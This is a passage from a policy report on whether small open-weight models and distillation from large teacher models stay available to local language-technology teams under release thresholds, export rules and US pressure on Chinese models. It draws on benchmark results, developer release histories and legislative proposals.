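| Training on the teacher's text | Ordinary paid access | Yes, where the terms allow |

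### How much small models gain from large teachers

The best-known evidence comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek that compares two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. One version went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards correct answers. The other was distilled, meaning that it learned only from text, in this case 800,000 samples written with DeepSeek-R1, a model about twenty times larger. On AIME 2024, an American competition with 30 difficult mathematics problems, the distilled version got 72.6 percent right and the other got 47.0 percent.

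Alibaba reported a similar advantage for its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, as the table shows.

| Student | Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, DeepSeek's experiment | AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, 920 examples | AIME 2024 | 50.6 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Average of several tests | 58.9 | 60.7 |

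The Qwen3-8B experiment in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) used 1,800 GPU-hours for on-policy distillation and 17,920 for reinforcement learning. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the teacher model. Both versions had already trained on text from larger models, so the experiment compares two ways to finish training a distilled model and doesn't show what an 8-billion-parameter model could do without a teacher.

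*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports the 920-example result, again using examples written by DeepSeek-R1. The best model it was compared with had trained on 17,000 problems. In Mistral's result, cited in *Scale or Reason?* (2025), however, a larger teacher added less than 2 points.

Results from 2026 make the teacher's size look less important. In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, Ma (2026) trained the same 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with different teachers and tested it on 172 programming problems, marked from 0 to 100. The model scored 7.1 before training.

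| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the student, improved by reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.4 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, 125 billion parameters | 35.0 | 3.2 |

The two stronger teachers made the student worse. They gave low probabilities to the student's own reasoning, and training cut that reasoning from more than 50,000 tokens per problem to a few thousand. Ma then predicted, before running the test, that a 1.5-billion-parameter student would learn more mathematics from an improved copy of itself than from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. The student did learn more from the improved copy, by 7 percentage points.

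Strong teachers may still be useful despite these experiments. Alibaba's method first trains the student on the teacher's text, which brings the student closer to the teacher before scoring begins. When Ma tried that order with Flash, the collapse disappeared, but the gain was small. The student's programs scored 6.9 after the text stage and between 6.8 and 8.9 after five rounds of scoring.

Producing the improved copy took about 1,243 GPU-hours, or $6,200 at the $5 per chip-hour assumed earlier, which a university could afford. The reinforcement learning required no larger teacher. But Alibaba had probably already distilled the released student from larger models, as it did with the small Qwen3 models, so some of the student's starting ability may have come from a large teacher.

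In *How to Train Your Little Dragon* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned to optimise programs for graphics chips from an automated search and from running the resulting programs. It produced a correct program on the first attempt 91 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5, the best of the large models tested.

Both successes depended on software that could check every answer. The Kano team has no program that can check whether advice to a nurse in Hausa is correct. Its alternatives are nurses, who are expensive, and a larger model with more medical knowledge. Large teacher models therefore matter more for open-ended advice than the programming results suggest, though nobody has run the equivalent experiment on medical questions in Hausa.

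A teacher also saves computing time when several students share it. In *RLiD* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 11 to 14 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning without a teacher to succeed at 80 to 86 percent of simulated household tasks. A student that first copied a trained teacher's choices reached 99 to 100 percent with 2 to 3 GPU-hours. Training the teacher took about 8 GPU-hours, so the first student saved little overall, but later students would save much more.

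### Distillation inside the company

A release threshold would not stop a developer from using a withheld model to train smaller ones. Google trains its small open Gemma models on the token probabilities that larger models produce. Meta used Behemoth, an unreleased model with about 2 trillion parameters, to help train the Llama 4 models it published in 2025.

Mistral's is the best-documented case of small models learning from a withheld large one. Liu and colleagues built models with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters by pruning Mistral Small 3.1, an open model with 24 billion, and training the pruned models to match its probabilities. For fine-tuning, they used Mistral Medium 3, a stronger model whose weights Mistral does not publish. The smaller models trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3. Even so, the 14-billion-parameter version beat Qwen3-14B in mathematics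 by 67.6 to 62.0 and trailed it slightly in multilingual knowledge, at 74.2 to 75.4. Anyone may download and modify the three models.

Liu and colleagues also tried Medium as the teacher during pretraining, but the students performed worse than those taught by the smaller open model. Medium, the stronger model, did help during fine-tuning. A developer with a very large closed model may therefore use it mainly in the last stages of training a small one.

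Distilling a model from a much larger one doesn't guarantee that it will be good. The base version of Qwen3-32B beat the base version of Llama 4 Scout, which Meta said was distilled from Behemoth, on all 15 tests that Alibaba ran. Scout has 109 billion parameters, though it uses only 17 billion for each token.

Local teams would get the student model, but the developer would choose its size, its licence and the questions that the teacher answers during training. If few of those questions are in Hausa, the student will learn little of the teacher's Hausa, and the Kano team can't repeat the process with better questions. Local teams would also depend on the developer continuing to publish small models.

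### Buying the teacher's answers

The Kano team could pay for answers from a closed model and fine-tune on them. At the prices quoted earlier, the 25 million tokens in its fine-tuning set would cost about $85 from Kimi, $625 from Claude Opus 4.7 or $750 from GPT-5.5. A set the size of DeepSeek's, with 800,000 samples, would be a national project, costing about $100,000 from Claude if each sample ran to 5,000 tokens.

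Contracts are a bigger obstacle than price. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models. A cautious university lawyer might count even a Hausa assistant for nurses as a competing model, especially if the team wants to publish the weights. Teams can avoid the problem by using open teacher models whose licences permit training on outputs. SEA-LION's developers, for example, used open teacher models.

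Closed providers also hide part of what a student model would learn from, often showing only a summary of their models' reasoning. The samples from DeepSeek-R1 included its full reasoning, which makes such small sets effective. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic also stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, to make reasoning harder to extract.

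China's draft export rules do not control API access, so a team could still train a small model on the answers of a withheld Chinese model. The team would have to send its training questions to the large model's developer.

### Smaller open teachers

The remaining teacher for small models is the best open model below the threshold. Researchers outside the large companies already use such teachers. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) uses Qwen3-30B-A3B to teach models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Gemma 4 31B to teach a smaller Gemma. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) uses the same Qwen teacher for students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

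These teachers would remain available under every compute threshold now in law. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 36 trillion tokens took roughly:

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP

That is less than a tenth of the EU's threshold and less than a hundredth of 10^26. Because the weights are public, outsiders can use all the methods in the table above, including on-policy distillation.

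A team can also combine teachers. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes sending each question to a teacher that specialises in its subject. The Kano team could use a medical model for treatment questions and a general one for everything else. The teacher doesn't have to be larger than the student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses two versions of a weaker model, from before and after reinforcement learning, to guide a stronger student.

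Teams would lose some improvement over time. Open teacher models below the release limit would still get better if developers kept publishing them, but the gap between them and the best closed models might grow. This may matter little for mathematics and programming, where student models can check their own answers. It may matter more for specialised medical knowledge, because a student model can't learn facts from a teacher model that lacks them.

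### Teachers for languages with little text

Local teams often lack good example answers in their language, and the cheapest source is a "teacher" model that writes them. *Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) tested whether the largest available model is the right choice of teacher. Ten models each wrote about 10,500 examples in Arabic, Czech, German, Spanish, Indonesian and Japanese. The researchers trained 240 student models on these examples, then scored each teacher on the quality of its examples and how well its students did, with zero as the average.

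| Teacher | Parameters | Six-language average | Arabic | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 32 billion | 0.71 | −0.06 | 1.15 |
| Command A | 111 billion | 0.55 | −1.36 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | Not disclosed | 0.46 | −1.12 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.14 | −0.96 | 0.18 |

The two best teachers were open models with about 30 billion parameters, well below any current threshold. Size did not reliably predict how well a model taught. Fluent answers and varied questions were better predictors, and so, usually, was belonging to the same model family as the student. The best teacher also depended on the language, as the Arabic and Indonesian columns show.

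This is encouraging for teams that would have to rely on smaller teachers, but none of the ten was a frontier model and all six main languages have plenty of text online. Miranda and colleagues' advice also worked in a test in Tagalog, though Hausa and Acholi are much harder cases.

For such languages, Sunbird AI's translation tests are more informative. The closed Gemini 2.5 Pro translated into Ugandan languages better than the open DeepSeek model, but the small Sunflower models did better than both. A local model may therefore be the best available source of Acholi training text.

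The Kano team could therefore have a large teacher write medical answers in English and a model adapted to Hausa translate them. The teacher's skill in Hausa would then matter little, and the team would need only the text it generates. *Polyglot Teachers* offers some support for this approach. It found that having the teacher answer existing questions, or questions translated from English, improved results for some teachers and languages. The student would still learn any translation errors, so Hausa speakers would need to check a sample of the translations.

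Losing access to a teacher model's weights would do more harm where no good local translator exists. A team with the weights of a strong multilingual model can train it further in a neglected language, then use it to train small ones. With only API access, the team can't improve the model's command of the language first.

### The American dispute over distillation

In 2026, American companies have been trying to stop others from distilling their closed models. According to Huxiu, Anthropic disclosed in February that about 24,000 fake accounts had exchanged 16 million messages with Claude, apparently to collect training data. OpenAI told a House committee that people at DeepSeek had found ways around its access limits. Kyle Chan told the same committee in April that Google DeepMind had documented similar campaigns (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026).

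The release of Kimi K3 in July turned this into an argument about open weights. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) cites evidence that Kimi K3 sometimes identified itself as Claude and that its predecessor behaved much like one Claude model. Both observations fit the accusation, but the models could also have picked up these traits from the web, which now contains a great deal of text written by Claude.

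OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly asked the government to restrict open models built through unauthorised distillation. IDC's *In Defense of Open Models* (2026) replies that these companies already decide who may use their services and can limit or suspend suspicious accounts themselves. This is a fair point about small-scale copying, but it is less convincing when the copying is done through thousands of accounts that hide who controls them.

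The industry letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, calls distillation "a widely used technique for model improvement, evaluation, and validation" but asks for targeted laws and contracts against its use for unlawful extraction. The letter started with 25 signatories, and a later version lists more than 200 organisations, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

Some commentators don't distinguish honest distillation from distillation through false accounts. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) supports the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and describes distillation itself as something companies do through false accounts. A law based on that definition might overlook honest distillation, or might treat all distillation as theft. By contrast, according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?*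 (2026), Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said he would do nothing about Chinese distillation and suggested that there could be "an American distillation regime".

Policy has lagged behind the debate. Huxiu reported in July that the House had passed the model theft bill, which would use export controls and sanctions against foreign offenders, but Hansen was still urging its adoption in November. Zhou notes that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. American companies need a licence to export to organisations on that list. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) describes a milder proposal for the standards agency NIST to write guidance for companies.

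One way the dispute could affect the Kano team is through automated defences. The fake accounts in Anthropic's report averaged about 670 exchanges each. If the Kano team bought 25 million tokens in 500-token answers, it would make 50,000 requests from a single account, most of them similar questions sent by a script. A system designed to detect distillation could reasonably flag that account.

A crackdown on distillation could also affect the supply of open models. If Chinese developers rely heavily on the outputs of American models, losing access to them would weaken the next Qwen or Kimi, and so the teacher models and base models available in Kano. Kotasthane and colleagues treat distillation and more efficient designs as the two main reasons Chinese models are cheap to develop. Chan argues that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have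 made real advances of their own. If Chan is right, a crackdown would slow the progress of Chinese open models but not stop it.

### Whether laws count the teacher

A small student model could lose its exemption if a law added the teacher model's compute to the student's. The EU comes closest to doing so. A recital of the AI Act lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count towards a model's training compute, though recitals explain the law and create no duties.

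Generating the text adds little to the total compute. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so at two operations per parameter, generating the Kano team's 25 million tokens would take about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, which is less than a millionth of the EU's threshold.

Matching the teacher's probabilities throughout pretraining can add much more compute, because the teacher has to process every token the student trains on. For the largest Ministral 3 model, assuming 3 trillion tokens, the student's training took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP and the teacher's share about 1.4 × 10^23. Together that is about 4 percent of the EU's threshold of 10^25. If a teacher with 100 billion active parameters had processed all 14 trillion tokens for Gemma 3 27B, its share would have been 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the student's, and the total would have been about half the threshold.

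Counting the teacher's original training compute toward the small model's total would be far more drastic. If a developer spent 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a frontier model and distilled it into one with 4 billion parameters, the small model would then exceed every threshold now in law. The EU recital does not mention the teacher's original training. California's SB 53 counts a model's own training and any later modifications, and has no separate provision for teachers.

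The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 explicitly covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. By the earlier cost estimates, a distilled model with 8 billion parameters would cost $2.5 million, below that threshold, and one trained like Qwen3-14B would cost $11 million, above it. Lawmakers have since rewritten much of the act to resemble California's.

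Even under the 2025 wording, the duties applied to developers that had themselves spent more than $100 million on training compute, so the Kano team could have fine-tuned on a frontier model's answers without being covered by the law. But Google or Meta might have had to write safety plans for a small model distilled from a frontier one, which would have given them a reason to publish fewer such models or distill them from weaker ones.

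## Whether developers keep releasing small models when their largest stay closed

Companies that keep their best models closed have mostly kept publishing small ones. Google, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral have all done so since late 2025, though OpenAI has published only one family of open language models since 2019. These companies closed their best models by choice, whereas a law would also bind developers that want to publish theirs. American pressure on Chinese models is a more immediate risk to local teams than a limit on frontier models, because that pressure applies regardless of a model's size.

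### The record to late 2026

| Developer | Closed model | Smaller open models that followed | Parameters | Licence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025 | Gemma 4, April 2026 | About 2 to 31 billion | Apache 2.0 | 4 to 5 months |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | None by early December | – | – | – |
| OpenAI | o4-mini, April 2025 | gpt-oss, August 2025 | 21 and 117 billion | Apache 2.0 | 4 months |
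| OpenAI | GPT-5 and its successors, since August 2025 | None known | – | – | – |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | 30 billion | Apache 2.0 | 4 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max, 2025 | Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8, 2026 | 4 to 27 billion, and larger | Apache 2.0 for the 27-billion Qwen3.8 | Under a year |
| Mistral | Medium 3, 2025 | Ministral 3, late 2025 | 3, 8 and 14 billion | Apache 2.0 | Under a year |

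Google has the steadiest record, but the gaps between generations of its Gemma models have grown from four months to nine and then thirteen. Wikipedia's *Gemma (language model)* dates the four generations to February 2024, June 2024, March 2025 and April 2026. Google also adds models between generations, such as the 12-billion-parameter version for laptops it published in June 2026 (Lacombe and Martins, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*).

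Google released its current flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 13 October 2026. In late November, Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models* still presented Gemma 4 as the newest family. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that CellGemma, which predicts how cells respond to drugs, is also built on Gemma 4. The lack of a newer Gemma isn't yet a sign that Google has stopped releasing open models, because Gemma 4 came more than four months after Gemini 3 Pro, and the same delay would put the next Gemma in about March 2027.

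A company with closed flagship models can also let its open models lapse, as OpenAI has. After GPT-2 in 2019, it released no open language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI withheld the architecture, training data and methods behind its most advanced models, including GPT-5, which came out days after gpt-oss. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6 and later models, with no known successor to gpt-oss. *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, published by OpenAI in August 2026, reports speed tests of the company's own chip, and the open model it used was still gpt-oss-120b.

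The gpt-oss models would not suit the Kano team well in any case. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, calls them weak in general knowledge and in languages other than English. OpenAI also published only the fine-tuned reasoning versions, and continued pretraining works better on a model that has not been fine-tuned. Google DeepMind publishes Gemma 4, which supports more than 140 languages, both with and without fine-tuning.

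In the case closest to a safety rule, Meta withheld its flagship model after a safety review but still released a small one. According to consensusdrift, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that the flagship, Muse Spark, was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. Its chemical and biological capabilities had crossed Meta's high-risk threshold before Meta added safeguards. Four months later, Meta published the small model, Muse Glimmer, which Hugging Face (2026) describes as distilled from the closed Muse.

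Glimmer is also competitive. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* places it slightly behind Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B on an independent index. Glimmer needs little working memory for the text it is processing, about 52 kilobytes per token compared with 840 for Gemma 4 31B. For a patient file of 10,000 tokens, that is about half a gigabyte instead of more than eight. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model itself takes up about 15 gigabytes, so it fits on one good graphics card.

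Teams that had built on Llama waited nearly two years for a new small model from Meta. The last small Llama models date from 2024, and the smallest Llama 4 model, released in 2025, has 109 billion parameters. The gap began while Meta was still releasing large models. A company can therefore stop releasing small models because its plans change, even without any limit on large ones.

Alibaba, by contrast, has moved towards publishing its largest models. It sold Qwen3-Max only through its API while publishing most of the Qwen family, and in early 2026 consensusdrift saw signs that it would close more of its models. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* reports that Alibaba instead published Qwen3.8 in two sizes, with 27 billion and 2.4 trillion parameters. The smaller model's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell it, but the larger model's licence restricts commercial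 use.

Other developers have drawn a similar line between small and large models. The Decoder notes that Gemma 4 was the first Gemma released under Apache 2.0, after years under a more restrictive Google licence. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomes the same change at Meta. Moonshot put Kimi K3 under tighter terms than the smaller K2. These changes give local teams more legal freedom with the models they can run, but place more restrictions on companies that host the largest models.

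### Why a legal limit might work differently

All five companies in the table can sell their closed models at full price and release small open ones as a sideline. A legal limit would most affect Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which publish their best models and have built their reputations on them. RedMonk observes that Chinese open models typically have 70 billion parameters or more, while American ones are usually smaller. If those three companies couldn't publish their largest models, they might put more effort into small ones or become closed developers.

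Some evidence suggests that developers would keep releasing small models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, lists distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with as few as 1.5 billion parameters, and Z.ai published a lighter version of GLM-4.5 called Air. Interconnects argues that businesses want small, fast, specialised open models and that too few exist. A company barred from releasing its largest models could look for customers in that market. But all of this happened while the companies were free to publish everything, so it is weak evidence of what they would do under a limit.

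Competition from open models also complicates the comparison. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's success, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over openness. OpenAI announced an open model two months later and published gpt-oss that August. Every company in the table has faced competitors that give away models close to the frontier. If a law closed all of those models, companies would face less pressure to publish small ones.

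Developers would still have a reason to release small models if their largest stayed closed, because small models also compete with one another. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, says in remarks published by PodRocket that Google's Gemma 4 equals or beats Qwen models of the same size, after years in which researchers used Qwen by default. Google would still face that competition under a limit at 10^26 FLOP.

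A limit in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to publish. In his Interconnects forecasts for 2026, Lambert expects that if the United States banned open models above a compute threshold, another country would eventually train and release them. Training a model near the frontier costs little compared with serving it to millions of people, so a growing number of countries could do it. This argument fails if the United States and China adopt similar limits together.

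### Which motives would survive

Attracting developers is the motive for releasing small models most likely to survive if the largest stay closed, because developers mostly adopt small models. Google's *Gemma 4* reported more than 400 million downloads of Gemma and more than 100,000 variants by April 2026. Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that downloads had passed one billion by 20 August. Even allowing for automated downloads, Google has a large audience for models that no current legal threshold would affect.

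Alibaba is in a similar position, because more derivative models are built on Qwen than on any other model family. Luong describes a loop in which wide use brings improvements that attract more users. However, Interconnects finds that among the largest models, other developers' are more widely adopted than Qwen's. Qwen's popularity therefore depends mainly on its smaller models, and Alibaba could keep most of it without releasing the weights of another Max model.

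The link between free models and cloud sales is weaker. Webster suggests that Qwen users may send more business to China's cloud companies, but Airbnb is a counterexample. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises a congressional finding that Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on American infrastructure, where an assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

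Cases like this help to explain a dispute inside Alibaba. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites Chinese press reports from January 2026 that the technical team wanted to publish weights in full, while managers cared more about API revenue. A legal limit would settle the dispute in the managers' favour for the largest models. It might also make small releases easier to defend, since a free 9-billion-parameter model takes few customers from a paid flagship and may introduce people to the flagship. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told VentureBeat that gpt-oss was "complementary to our other products".

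Companies that sell hardware or services have a more secure motive for releasing models. NVIDIA publishes Nemotron because people who run it need chips, and IBM publishes its Granite models, which have 30 billion parameters or fewer, because it sells consulting around them. Neither business depends on publishing a frontier model. Small models are also cheap enough to give away. RedMonk quotes Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, on open models: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Training an 8-billion-parameter model costs far less, $2.5 million in chip time by the earlier estimate.

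Recruiting and raising money would suffer more. Webster observes that the attention DeepSeek received showed Chinese start-ups how an open release could attract investors and staff. DeepSeek earned that attention with a model that rivalled the best American ones. A small model that leads its size class also brings some prestige, but probably not enough to support a young company.

Another motive for releasing weights, winning customers' trust, might disappear if the largest models had to stay closed. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and changed course after DeepSeek-R1 came out. Li Zixuan, a director at the company, said a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". Customers want to run the model where the developer can't see their data. If Z.ai could publish only small models, customers would distrust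 its large one as they did before, and the small releases would do less for sales.

Chip shortages give Chinese companies another reason to publish large models in particular. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had about 5 percent of America's computing power, according to Cheung and Wang. A start-up without enough chips to serve every user can publish a model's weights and let other companies host it. Small models take much less computing power to serve, so a chip shortage would give companies little reason to publish them.

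Companies also publish models to weaken competitors. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, later disclosed in a lawsuit, Altman proposed releasing a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that could run on home computers (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thought it would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it harder for new companies to raise money. A frontier threshold would still allow this strategy. But OpenAI took almost three years to publish such a model, so the motive alone did not produce regular releases.

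### Why China's government supports openness

Some of the Chinese government's reasons for supporting open models also apply to small ones. At the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and Cheung and Wang say its main offer to them is access to models. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that accept the models will naturally accept the technical standards that come with them. Small models that run on local hardware are a good way to provide this access and spread the standards, because few of the members could run Kimi K3.

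Helping Chinese chipmakers is mainly a reason to release large models. When weights are public, a company such as Huawei can adapt its chips and software to them directly. Data-centre chips, which run large models, need this most. Officials also want government and financial users to run models offline on confidential data, but a developer could supply those users privately without publishing anything abroad.

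At a roundtable held by China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a three-level system. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open models, but would need a security assessment and an export licence for frontier ones, and would normally not publish models that bear on national security. This is an academic's proposal, but Cheung and Wang report that state media were explaining the same logic to the public by July. Under such a system, the government could restrict Kimi and still offer small Qwen models to developing countries as a gift.

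Public money makes this easier. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, and RedMonk mentions a national AI fund of about $8 billion. Companies that receive such support have a reason to follow official policy on openness, whether it favors or discourages open releases.

### Delay, caution and hosting

Registration delays would hardly matter to local teams at present. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights 11 days later, on 27 July, with no export procedure involved. RedMonk reports that this wait is typically 10 to 14 days for Chinese developers and often a hundred or more for American ones. DeepSeek and MiniMax took at most six days to register in October. Adding six days to Moonshot's 11 would make a user wait 17 days.

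SEA-LION's developers change base models about once a year, so even a three-month delay would affect them little. Between the last two generations, small Qwen models improved in general knowledge by about 5.5 points a year. At that pace, a model released three months earlier would score about 1.4 points lower.

Caution could do more damage because it has no fixed end. A company's lawyers may find it cheaper to avoid a supplier entirely than to check which of its models a rule covers. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) advised businesses to record the source, version, licence and hosting location of every base model and to test a replacement plan. That is sensible for any team, but it makes a free model more expensive to use. A large company can pay someone to keep these records, while a university project in Kano might choose another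 base model instead.

Hosting is another weak point because so many developers rely on one site, Hugging Face, an American company that must follow American sanctions. On 21 July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would examine prominent Chinese open models for stolen intellectual property and could impose sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026) reports that he mentioned the Entity List the next day.

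The Entity List restricts what American companies may send to an organisation, not what people may download from it. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 and still published the weights of GLM-5.3 in October 2026. Financial sanctions go further and generally forbid Americans to deal with the named company at all. If the Treasury sanctioned Alibaba, Hugging Face would have to decide whether hosting Qwen counted as dealing with the company. Lawyers could disagree, because American sanctions law exempts some published information, and a cautious site might remove the files until the Treasury clarified the rule.

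Such sanctions would cover a model with half a billion parameters as fully as one with 2.4 trillion. Hugging Face might also have doubts about Qwen's many derivatives, which include Sunflower. Local teams could still use Alibaba's own download site, ModelScope, or copies on private machines, but they would find it harder to discover new models and check that a file was genuine. Hugging Face has good reason to resist this outcome, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* lists it among the original signatories of the July letter against early restrictions.

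### American pressure on Chinese models

The US government had not banned Chinese open models by late July 2026, and most proposals since then have concerned use inside the United States. The most complete case for restriction is a joint report of 20 November by the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. It compares Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later paid billions of dollars to replace it.

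The chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Senator Tom Cotton has proposed a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models. The Pentagon already bars its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek.

These proposals select models by country of origin, which makes some sense given the chairmen's warning that Chinese models may behave differently from others in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. If a developer had trained a model to write insecure code for some users, a small version could have the same flaw as a large one, so a frontier threshold wouldn't address that risk. But a rule based on origin would miss dangerous models from other countries.

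A ban covering contractors could reach some projects abroad. Depending on the wording, an American consultancy running a health programme in northern Nigeria under a US government contract might have to avoid the Kano team's assistant if it were built on Qwen. The chairmen also want to work with allies on common rules, which could put similar pressure on European donors. Projects without American or allied money could keep using Qwen.

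The effect on Alibaba's motives is harder to judge. Losing American users would make Qwen less valuable as advertising, but Alibaba earned nothing from Airbnb or DoorDash. It might concentrate on Asia, Africa and the Middle East instead. The chairmen argue that Chinese developers have published weights to make other countries dependent and have already begun to charge for what they once gave away. If that is right, developing countries can expect fewer free Chinese models regardless of US policy. The restrictive licence on the largest Qwen model supports their argument, though Alibaba has so far kept releasing small ones.

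American policy could also add to the supply. The chairmen's first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones. The chairmen say the United States lacks an open model with the price and performance the market demands. That is much truer of large models than of small ones, since Gemma 4 and Glimmer already compete with small Qwen models.

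### How few suppliers there are

The Sovereign AI Index, which consensusdrift helped to write for the think tank CNAS, tracks 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Fifty of them develop language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 17 trained a model from scratch, 19 adapted an open one and 4 did both. The 23 projects that adapted a model name 36 base models in total, counting a model once for each project that uses it.

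| Supplier | Uses as a base | Share | Newest small open model in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Llama) | 14 | 39% | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion |
| Mistral (Mistral, Mixtral) | 7 | 19% | Ministral 3, 3 to 14 billion |
| Google (Gemma) | 6 | 17% | Gemma 4, about 2 to 31 billion |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | 14% | Qwen3.8, 27 billion |
| OpenAI (Whisper) | 3 | 8% | gpt-oss, 21 billion |
| Other | 1 | 3% | – |

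Four companies account for 32 of the 36 uses, or 89 percent. The only OpenAI model among them is Whisper, which transcribes speech and is not a language model. The counts stop in January 2026, include many rich countries, and leave out universities and companies without government backing, such as the imagined team in Kano.

American companies supplied the models for 23 of the 36 projects, and Alibaba for five. An American rule against publishing small models would therefore affect far more of these projects than a Chinese one, though neither government has proposed such a rule. The balance is shifting toward Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen gained one new project in each quarter of 2025, two in Thailand and one each in the United Arab Emirates and Uganda. consensusdrift estimates that if this continued, Chinese models could be the base for about a quarter of new projects by the end of 2027.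 No new project in the index used Mistral after February 2025, although Morocco has since agreed with the company to develop models in Arabic, Darija and Amazigh.

Teams that work in neglected languages have less choice than the table suggests. Meta designed Glimmer for tasks such as coding and document analysis, and gpt-oss is weak outside English. Gemma and Qwen are the families that both SEA-LION and Sunflower have used in 2026. Teams could manage without one of them if the other continued. Lambert reports that researchers have found recent Qwen models awkward to train further and have complained less about Gemma. Losing both would leave African and South-East Asian teams with Mistral's small models, Tiny Aya, and base models that are weaker in their languages.

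Some of the projects may also become suppliers. Of the 50 in the index, 43 publish their weights in some form or have said they will, so one country can build on a model that another country's government paid for. SEA-LION has already used Switzerland's Apertus as a base. Japan, South Korea, Germany and India are also training models from scratch. Most of these countries will prioritize training text in their own languages, and India is the only one of them that has to cover many languages with little text online.

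## How thresholds come to cover smaller models

A release threshold that exempts small models when it takes effect may cover them a few years later. This threshold creep can happen because developers train small models with more compute, because small models gain abilities that only frontier models used to have, or because officials move the threshold. The training compute of some models with about 30 billion parameters could soon exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it is still far below 10^26. Growing ability is the more serious problem, since models that run on one gaming card have matched frontier models on public tests within about a year.

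### More compute in the same number of parameters

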